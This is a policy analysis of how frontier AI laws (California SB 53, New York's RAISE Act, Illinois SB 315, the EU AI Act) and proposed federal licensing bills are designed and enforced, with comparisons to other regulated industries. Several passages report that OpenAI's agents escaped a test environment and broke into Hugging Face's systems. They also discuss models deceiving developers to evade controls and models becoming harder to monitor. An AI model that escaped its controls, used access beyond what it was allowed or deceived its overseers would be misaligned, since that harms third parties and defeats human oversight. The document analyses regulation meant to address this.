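The choice of comparison matters as much as the resemblance. The table gives the record of five other industries in the United States.

| Industry | First binding federal rules | What prompted them | Complaints that the rules were too weak | Complaints that they were too strict |
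|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1926 | The industry asked for them | The regulator trusted Boeing too much before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 | Control of fares and routes kept prices high until Congress began to end it in 1978 |
| Medicines | 1906, with proof of safety before sale from 1938 | Fraudulent products, then 107 deaths from one medicine | Before 1962, companies did not have to prove that a drug worked | Approvals took too long, especially before 1992 |
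| Biotechnology | 1976, for federally funded laboratories | Scientists' own warnings | Companies can sell many genetically modified foods without formal approval | Modified crops face extra rules even when they are no riskier than others |
| Nuclear power | 1946, eight years before Congress allowed commercial plants | The atomic bomb | In the 1960s, standards for radiation and reactor safety were not rigorous enough | Licensing makes new plants slow and expensive to build |
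| Finance | 1933 for new share issues, 2010 for most derivatives | The crashes of 1929 and 2008 | Before 2008, regulators left the riskiest products alone | Since 2010, compliance has cost small banks too much |

Medicines are the clearest case of rules that followed deaths. Under the 1906 law, the government had to prove that a drug's label was false before it could take the drug off the market. Congress later banned false therapeutic claims, but only if the seller intended to defraud. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes a former shirt salesman who sold a weed extract as a treatment for diabetes. The government showed a jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but lost the case. A bill to replace the law stalled after 1933, until a company sold a medicine containing a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze.

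In aviation, by contrast, industry leaders urged Congress to act because they believed the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action, according to the Federal Aviation Administration. The first regulations required commercial pilots to have licences, and the government also began certifying aircraft as safe to fly. Airlines had good reason to want this, since crashes frighten the people who buy tickets. An AI company has a weaker reason to want regulation when the victims of its product are not its customers, as when hackers use it to attack a hospital.

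Biotechnology researchers voluntarily stopped dangerous experiments in the 1970s. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on conditions for starting again, which shaped the government's guidelines. Vermeer thinks this worked because the researchers were a small group who agreed on the risks. In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause, but many of the people who signed it carried on with their work.

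The same industry can attract both complaints, as nuclear power has. The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as keep it safe. Attacks on its safety record led Congress to abolish it in 1974 and give the two jobs to different agencies, according to *Our History*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to speed up licensing. In September 2026 the agency proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules, under an order to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power (Law360, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*). That sounds rather like the mixture of duties that Congress had tried to end. In October the NRC finished a narrower change, which lets companies support their applications with data from government test reactors (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

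Finance before 2008 is the closest match to the platforms. In 1998 the head of the agency that oversees futures markets wanted to consider rules for privately traded derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a share price. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve objected, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation. In 2008 the government had to rescue the insurer AIG, which had sold huge amounts of them. Congress brought most derivatives under federal rules in 2010.

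In three of the five industries, rules came before any single disaster forced Congress to act. In each of the three, an influential group wanted rules early. In aviation it was the companies, in biotechnology the scientists, and in nuclear power the government itself. Early rules for AI have some support from all three groups. This is a reason to expect rules to come sooner for AI than they did for platforms, although five cases are too few to be confident.

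### What goes wrong when platforms are the only example

Critics write about platforms largely because they think regulation failed there, so the history of platforms alone cannot show how often regulation fails. Suppose governments have dealt with 20 new technologies and regulated six of them too little. A critic who studies only those six will find that governments failed every time, when the real failure rate is 30%.

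The platform cases are also less independent than they look. Google, Facebook and Amazon grew up in the same country and decades, under Section 230 and the same gaps in privacy law. One set of political decisions affected all three, so they are closer to one case than three. The derivatives exemption came from the same administration and much the same Congress as 1990s internet policy, so finance is not a fully separate case either.

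Platform regulation is also unfinished. The internet laws of 1996 are now thirty years old, and drug regulation was still weak at that age. The first federal drug law passed in 1906, but the government did not require companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it until 1938. In 1936, dishonest sellers were still winning in court and a stronger bill was stuck in Congress, so an observer might reasonably have concluded that the government would never control drug companies.

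Comparisons with a wider range of technologies have their own biases. Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) uses commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. Such lists rarely include technologies that needed no special rules, because those technologies have no regulatory history to study. A witness in Canada's Parliament said that many people who warned about past technologies were wrong about their effects, but that some were right, as with nuclear weapons (openparliament.ca).

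The wider record gives more reason than the history of platforms to expect strict rules eventually, but it also suggests that a disaster might have to happen first. The 107 deaths in 1937 were few enough for the country to learn from them and recover. If an AI disaster were much larger, a strict law passed the following year would do little to make up for the harm.

### Regulatory debt

Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart's argument about "regulatory debt" does not require AI to resemble the platforms, because AI companies depend on them. Developers train models on data from the web, social networks and data brokers, and run them on rented cloud computers. People reach the models through search engines, browsers and app stores. Ramzanali and Lenhart say the United States never dealt with the problems in those markets, so a law covering only a few frontier developers would be "wholly incomplete".

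The comparison with debt is meant to show that repairs get harder the longer Congress waits. Ramzanali argued earlier, in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026), that Congress should have passed a privacy law at least a decade ago, updated antitrust law and dealt with social media's harms as they arose. Ramzanali and Lenhart now want a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data protection, and to prepare for future technologies.

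The argument from the history of platforms is strong on competition. Google owns a leading AI model, a search engine, a browser and the Android system that runs most of the world's phones, so a rival chatbot may have to reach its users through Google. The argument is weaker on catastrophic risk, since a privacy law would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July. Old laws are also sometimes an adequate substitute for new ones. The states used long-standing laws against deception to get more from Meta than Congress ever had.

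Calling the missing laws a debt also assumes they would have been worth having, which defenders of the light-touch approach deny. And a government that tries to rebuild everything at once may take years to pass anything. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that narrow laws for frontier developers "may be necessary today", so their plan need not delay those laws.

### Could regret produce bad laws?

Legislators who regret leaving social media alone might overreact to AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) calls the bill's measures some of the most radical in the history of American legislation.

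Opponents of early rules often cite Britain's red flag laws. An act of 1865 limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. A paper from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) warns that regulating today's AI like older software would repeat the mistake, by losing new benefits and targeting the wrong harms. But Parliament passed the 1865 act about twenty years before the first petrol cars, and the act did its damage because Parliament left it largely in place until 1896. The example therefore supports revising laws more than it supports delaying them.

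The International Center for Law & Economics argues more generally for waiting when regulators know little about a technology, because the costs of detailed rules then often exceed the benefits, and waiting lets officials learn. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and is equally likely to prevent $3 billion of harm a year or none. If the government adopts it now and keeps it for ten years, the expected net gain is $5 billion. If the government waits a year to learn whether the harm is real, and adopts the rule only if it is, the expected net gain over the same ten years is $9 billion.

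The advantage of waiting disappears if the government is slow to act on what it learns. If Congress needs five more years to pass the rule, only four years of benefit remain and the expected gain falls to $4 billion, which is less than the gain from acting at once. The history of platforms is a useful guide to this risk, because Congress has still not passed the privacy law that the FTC asked for in 2000. Waiting would also be a mistake if the first year's harm could be irreversible. Rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them, which the Center itself suggests, would limit the cost of acting too early.

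Steamboat regulation is a good test of whether haste makes bad law. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a safety law that July. It required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but didn't define "safe", and accidents continued. In 1852 at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, which had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers. Congress took just 33 days to pass a much better law, which required pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers.

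*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* treats both laws as warnings about haste, but the law Congress passed faster was better, probably because Congress had 14 years of experience with the first. The later law's main weakness was local enforcement. It already required proper inspections in 1865, when the *Sultana*, carrying more than 2,400 people, exploded with a badly repaired boiler and killed over 1,700. Congress created a national inspection service six years later.

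Fears that AI regulation will be too weak and fears that it will be too heavy could both prove right, because they are mostly about different laws. R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) predicts that states will keep adding rules on chatbots, deepfakes and pricing algorithms while Congress passes no comprehensive law. Its main concern is that small companies building products on other companies' models could have to follow fifty sets of rules while the developers of the most powerful models face only a few.

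## How are the first frontier AI laws enforced?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law aimed at developers of the most powerful AI models. All four laws require companies to plan for severe risks and report serious incidents, but not to get approval before releasing a model. None had led to a publicly announced fine by early December 2026. It is too early to call that weak enforcement, because the New York and Illinois laws start in 2027 and the EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

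California's SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. New York's RAISE Act requires the same safety frameworks and reports on new models, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer their models across the country. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

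### What the four laws require

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including its affiliates' revenue. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Only large developers need a safety framework, and only they can be fined, so a smaller developer that hides an incident would break the law but could not be fined under it.

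The frameworks cover only "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover a chatbot that gradually makes thousands of teenagers dependent on it.

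| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main companies covered | Those with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Those offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above about 10^25 operations |
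| Public documents | Safety framework, and a summary of risks for each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly outside audit, required from 2028 | Summary of training data |
| Documents for officials | Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models, usually every three months | Same as California, plus a statement naming the main owners | Same as New York | Technical documents on request, and safety documents from companies that signed a voluntary code |
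| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Same as New York | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, with the state emergency agency | European Commission |
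| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for staff who manage the most serious risks | General state labour law | Similar to California | EU whistleblower law |

New York and Illinois also impose a requirement that resembles a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), a large developer may not build or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement of who owns it and whom officials can contact. But the law does not list grounds on which officials can reject a company, and a company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Unlike SB 53, both states' laws also make large developers share the cost of administering them. This may be more useful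 than the filing requirement, because it makes enforcers less dependent on what the legislature gives them each year.

### The company writes the standard

SB 53 is based on "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Governor Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that developers have most of the technical knowledge, so the law trusts them to choose their own safety methods and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then check what the companies say.

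A framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about it, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages risks when its own staff use a model heavily. The law's weak point is that it requires a company to follow its own framework but does not set a maximum acceptable level of danger or specify a safeguard that every company must have.

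The law gives developers a reason to make their frameworks vaguer. A developer that promises outside experts will test every new model for 30 days can owe $1 million if it skips the tests once, while one that promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate" can skip them every time without breaking its promise. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

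European law has had similar trouble with companies that assess themselves, as the Temu and Meta cases under the Digital Services Act showed, but the Commission could at least fine Temu for a poor assessment. In California, a framework that addresses all ten subjects seems legal even if its promises are weak.

There is still a decent case for starting with mandatory transparency, which the American Enterprise Institute calls "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, and SB 53 is supposed to ease it by giving officials evidence they can use to write better laws later. This approach is sensible if officials get that evidence and legislators act on it.

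The law also made companies' existing safety promises easier to enforce. Before 2026, officials generally could not punish a company for ignoring its own safety policy unless they showed that the policy had deceived people. California's attorney general now has to show only that the company did not follow it. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith.

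Some of the people who worked on the Carnegie report have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, is at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. Cuéllar and Ball worked on the report before they moved, and it recommends that California strengthen its checks on companies, which one would not expect from people doing the industry a favour. Even so, moves like these between policy work and industry raise concerns about a revolving door.

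### Who checks?

SB 53 relies far more on trusting companies than on verifying their compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

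The text of SB 53 largely supports the objection. It does not provide for inspectors or require an outside audit. Illinois will require an audit from 2028. A developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments and may redact its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the unredacted versions for five years, so the evidence should still exist if an investigator asks for it.

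Investigators can demand information from a developer. In late September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law. A subpoena is a real means of verification, but this one came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, and a developer whose failures stay internal may never receive one.

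Employees are important to enforcement. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation or a substantial danger to the public. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous complaints and give the person who complained monthly updates on the investigation.

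The special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees a skipped test must rely on California's older whistleblower law. The special protection also does not cover telling a journalist or an outside research group.

New York may check AI companies more than California does. Its new office can write rules, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) says the office may consider requiring companies to report or publish more than the statute lists. For example, it could ask for more details after an incident without waiting for another bill. It is not yet clear whether the office will hire people who can evaluate what companies report.

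### When is an incident serious enough to report?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the incident, though most people would call it serious.

The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury.
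2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody is known to have died or been hurt in the attack, and there is no sign that it did $1 billion of damage, so only the fourth category could apply. Under that category, OpenAI would have had to report the attack if its agents had deceived the company to evade its controls and this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. There is a good argument that it did, but a company's lawyers could argue that it didn't. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same four categories, so its shorter deadline would not settle whether OpenAI had to report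 the attack.

The reporting deadlines also start only once the company notices an incident. California gives the developer 15 days from discovering it. In New York, the developer has 72 hours after deciding that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe one has, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A company with poor monitoring could therefore report very little to the state without missing a deadline.

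The EU has a similar gap. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's interpretation and the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI signed, also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI could also argue that the Act applies only to models on the European market, whereas the agents in July were running on experimental ones.

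None of this matters much if companies report more than the law requires, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in January 2027. Singer and colleagues say California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Revising the definition seems a good first step.

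### Accusations in California

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least twice. In February 2026 it said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with strong hacking skills, without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI, which wrote the framework and was the first to interpret it, answered that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

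The second accusation came in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that is right, this case would be simpler than the first, since an official can check whether a document exists without expertise in AI.

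California had not announced a penalty over either accusation by early December. In November, it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, in the first big case against a frontier developer in California. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than the AI industry, instead of SB 53.

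In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company said the state should amend the law "to expand safeguards", *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports (Chen, 2026). Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack the same month, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to look cooperative, though its own accident may also have persuaded it that the law was too weak.

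### Europe's four steps

The European Commission has stronger powers than any of the three states. They apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can take four steps:

1. It can demand documents and information. Refusing to answer, or giving a misleading answer, can lead to a fine even if the model is perfectly safe.
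2. It can evaluate the model, if the answers are not enough or if it suspects a systemic risk. Independent experts can do the work, and the company must give them access. A panel of scientists advising the Commission can also raise the alarm.
3. It can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or take it off the European market. The company can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.
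4. It can fine the company, which has a right to be heard first and can challenge the fine in court.

By late November 2026, the Commission had publicly taken only the first step. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices since. It had also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. California's incident form, by contrast, requires little more than the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether the company was using the model internally.

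The Commission will have trouble checking the answers. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the powers began. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for 2030. A team of 36 can examine a few models closely, but probably not every new model from every large developer.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell have asked EU leaders for full enforcement. They want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to develop ways of checking those declarations, for example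 on how much computing power a company used. Critics make much the same objection to SB 53, although the EU has the legal power to look inside a model, a power that SB 53 does not give California.

The lack of a fine under the AI Act after four months is weak evidence of how the Act will be enforced, since the first fines under the Digital Markets Act came 13 months after its duties began. It would be stronger evidence if the Commission received poor answers about the July attack and did nothing for another year.

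### Eighteen minutes of revenue

In all three states, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. For a company that has just reached $500 million in annual revenue, this is 0.2% of revenue. For a company with $30 billion, it is about 0.003%, or about 18 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $900 million for the larger company, or 11 days of revenue. For the smaller one, 3% would be $15 million, though the EU could fine it slightly more because its limit is never below €15 million.

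To apply the expected-penalty test, suppose a company with $30 billion in revenue could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a risk assessment that its framework promises and launching a model a month early. In California, a $1 million fine would equal 1% of that gain, even if it were certain and immediate.

The total could be higher if a court found many violations, but SB 53 does not say how to count them. If a court counted each of the 30 days as a separate violation, California could collect at most $30 million. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), New York could collect $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 29, for a total of $88 million, which is still less than the company gained. The fines in Illinois are the same, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*.

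New York's bill originally set maximum fines of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature agreed on lower ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Critics can fairly cite this as an example of a rule being weakened before it became law. But the company in the example earns $30 million in revenue in less than nine hours, so the original fine would not have deterred it much either.

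In Europe, skipping the assessment looks riskier. If the company expected to pay the maximum fine of $900 million immediately, an 11% chance of punishment would cancel the gain. If it expected to pay after four years and applied a discount rate of 10% a year, the chance would have to be about 16%. But the Commission rarely imposes fines near the maximum. Its July 2026 fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act was about a fortieth of what the law allowed. A fortieth of $900 million is $22.5 million, and at that level the company would be better off breaking the rule even if it were certain to be caught.

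Small fines can still get companies to comply when complying costs little. If a required report costs $50,000 in staff time, and skipping it carries a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected cost of skipping it is $100,000, so the company should write the report. The same reasoning applies to much of what SB 53 requires, such as publishing a framework and sending the state a summary every three months.

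An incident report is easy to write, but sending it could expose a company to a costly investigation or lawsuit. The states have reduced that risk by keeping the reports out of public records. This is a reasonable trade, but it gives up some of the publicity that a disclosure law normally relies on. And if a company thinks an incident could cost it $50 million in court, a $1 million fine for hiding the incident will not persuade it to report.

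### What publicity and court orders add

Bad publicity can hurt a developer more than these fines. A company with $30 billion in revenue would lose $30 million if customers stopped trusting its safety promises and its sales fell by 0.1%. Banks, hospitals and governments buy a lot of AI, and they have lawyers who read safety documents. The published frameworks also let a small group like the Midas Project do some of the state's enforcement work for free.

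It is uncertain how much customers will care, since the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon may not be among them. Buyers may also prefer the most capable model to the one with the most careful documentation. Publicity therefore gives companies some incentive to comply beyond the fines, mostly those that sell to cautious buyers, but it would be unwise to rely on it to prevent the worst harms.

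A court order can change what a company does, but SB 53 has no provision for ordering a developer to fix its framework or withdraw a model. The only orders it mentions protect whistleblowers. An attorney general who wants to stop dangerous conduct has to use other laws, as Bonta is trying to do in the case against OpenAI.

The Commission can restrict a model under the AI Act itself, and this is probably its most powerful threat. If the company in the example earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, two months off that market would cost it $1 billion in sales, more than the largest possible fine. European businesses would also lose a product they rely on, and the American government would probably object, as it has to much smaller measures. So the Commission is unlikely to restrict models often. It may not need to, since a company facing that kind of loss has a good reason to offer commitments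 first.

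## Should frontier models need approval, and who should check them?

People who think the first frontier AI laws leave too much checking to developers have proposed three main alternatives. A government agency could approve each model before release. An industry-funded body could test models under an agency's supervision. Or developers could hire private examiners licensed by the government.

| | Government approval | Industry-funded body | Licensed private examiners |
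|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check | A plan to release a model above a set level of computing power or ability | A plan to release a frontier model | A yearly deadline, or the company's decision to take part |
| Who checks | Agency staff or national laboratories | The body's own experts | An examiner the company hires |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or applicants through fees | All the members together | The company under examination |
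| What happens on failure | No release until the company fixes the problem | Little while the scheme is voluntary, no American release once it is compulsory | A bad report, a fine or the loss of a legal protection |
| Likeliest route to capture | Officials rely on companies for information and staff | The biggest members shape the standards | Examiners go easy on clients to keep them |

### What a licence would involve

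In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the academic case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons for acting before harm occurs: a model can have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and the abilities soon become available to other people. They suggested licensing the release of such models and perhaps their training, but thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023.

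Under a licensing scheme, a developer whose model crossed a threshold would send the agency a risk assessment and give examiners access to the model. The examiners would try to get the model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The agency could then approve the model, limit who may use it, or refuse approval until the company fixed the problem. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, calls for mandatory vetting to decide whether a model is safe to release. It points out that the United States has long regulated other risky products before they go on sale.

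Licensing is attractive because the company has to satisfy the officials, as a drug manufacturer does. An applicant that withholds information from the agency only delays its own product, and a month's delay can cost a large developer far more than the fines in the state laws.

But officials also need to know what evidence would be enough to approve a model. A drug regulator can ask for a trial comparing patients who took a drug with patients who did not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that there is no settled science for assessing frontier AI. Models soon reach the top scores on standard tests, results come without margins of error, and a certificate can go out of date because the developer keeps changing the model.

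A review is worth the delay only if the tests are good enough. Suppose a new model would bring the public $1 billion of benefits a month, and a review takes a month. To justify the delay, the review would have to cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by at least one percentage point. If one model in 50 would cause such a disaster, the examiners would have to catch half of the dangerous models. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, they would have to catch only one in 20 of them. People who agree about how good the tests are can therefore still disagree about licensing if they have different views of the worst case.

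An approval agency could be too lenient or too cautious. Its examiners could become lenient because they would depend on the companies for access and expertise. They could become too cautious because an official who approved a model that later killed people would face hearings and bad press, while one who delayed a harmless model for six months would get complaints mostly from its developer. Critics of drug regulation have long complained about such caution. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after Congress began to require proof that they worked, though fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too.

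Release may also be the wrong time to check models. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on experimental models, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked Senate leaders for independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Such examination would cover more of the danger, but it would put examiners inside a company's research, which is much more intrusive than inspecting a finished product.

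### Bills that stop short of a licence

Most federal bills that people describe as licensing would not let the government refuse a model. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a Department of Energy testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials on request, potentially including a model's code, weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. They could not deploy a system until they had done so. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for non-compliance at $1 million a day or more.

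A company that handed over everything and got alarming test results could still release its model, because the bill sets no pass mark. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no direct power to regulate developers and no new money, but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. That is plausible, since the department would also have to send Congress a yearly recommendation for federal oversight. Opponents of licensing therefore have reason to worry about the bill, even though those who want licensing could reasonably think it insufficient.

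Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, from July 2026, would give the government less time and no veto. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, but would not need its approval or have to fix what it found, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The text from Warner's office (2026) covers models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health. This definition will not go out of date as computing gets cheaper, but someone has to test a model to know whether the law covers it. The minimum fine would be $100,000 a day while the model remains available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.

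In the earlier example, a company gains $100 million by launching a month early. Thirty days of the minimum fine would cost it $30 million under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and $3 million under Warner's, though courts could impose more under either. In the House, the Frontier Act would instead make $1 million the maximum fine for each violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office.

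A draft from Senate negotiators comes closest to a licence. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would let Washington block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on the legislation, and that Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. Cruz had led the attempt to ban state AI laws the year before, so a power to block models is a big step for him, though the draft would also override state laws.

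Whether that is a good trade depends on what the states would lose. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for a single statute that preempts state law, calling a patchwork costly and confusing. A federal power to stop a dangerous model could be worth more than several state disclosure laws, but a federal disclosure law would offer much less in exchange. The main reporting duties in the House's June draft, the Great American AI Act, already follow the state laws closely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

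None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. In September Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on theirs, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Sriram Krishnan, an outgoing White House adviser, had already ruled out formal licensing in July (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). At the state level, CSIS found that the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

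Solender points out that Congress now passes big bipartisan laws mostly after crises. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii told Honolulu Civil Beat that Congress needs to pass AI safety rules before something "horrifying" happens (Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

### A new agency and the president's power to fire

Some politicians want to create a new agency for AI rather than give the work to an existing one. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would set up a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Gold reports that Representative Ro Khanna also wants a new agency, along with certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies. A specialised agency could build expertise that a department with many other jobs would not. But it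 could also come to see its future as tied to the industry's, as critics said of the Atomic Energy Commission.

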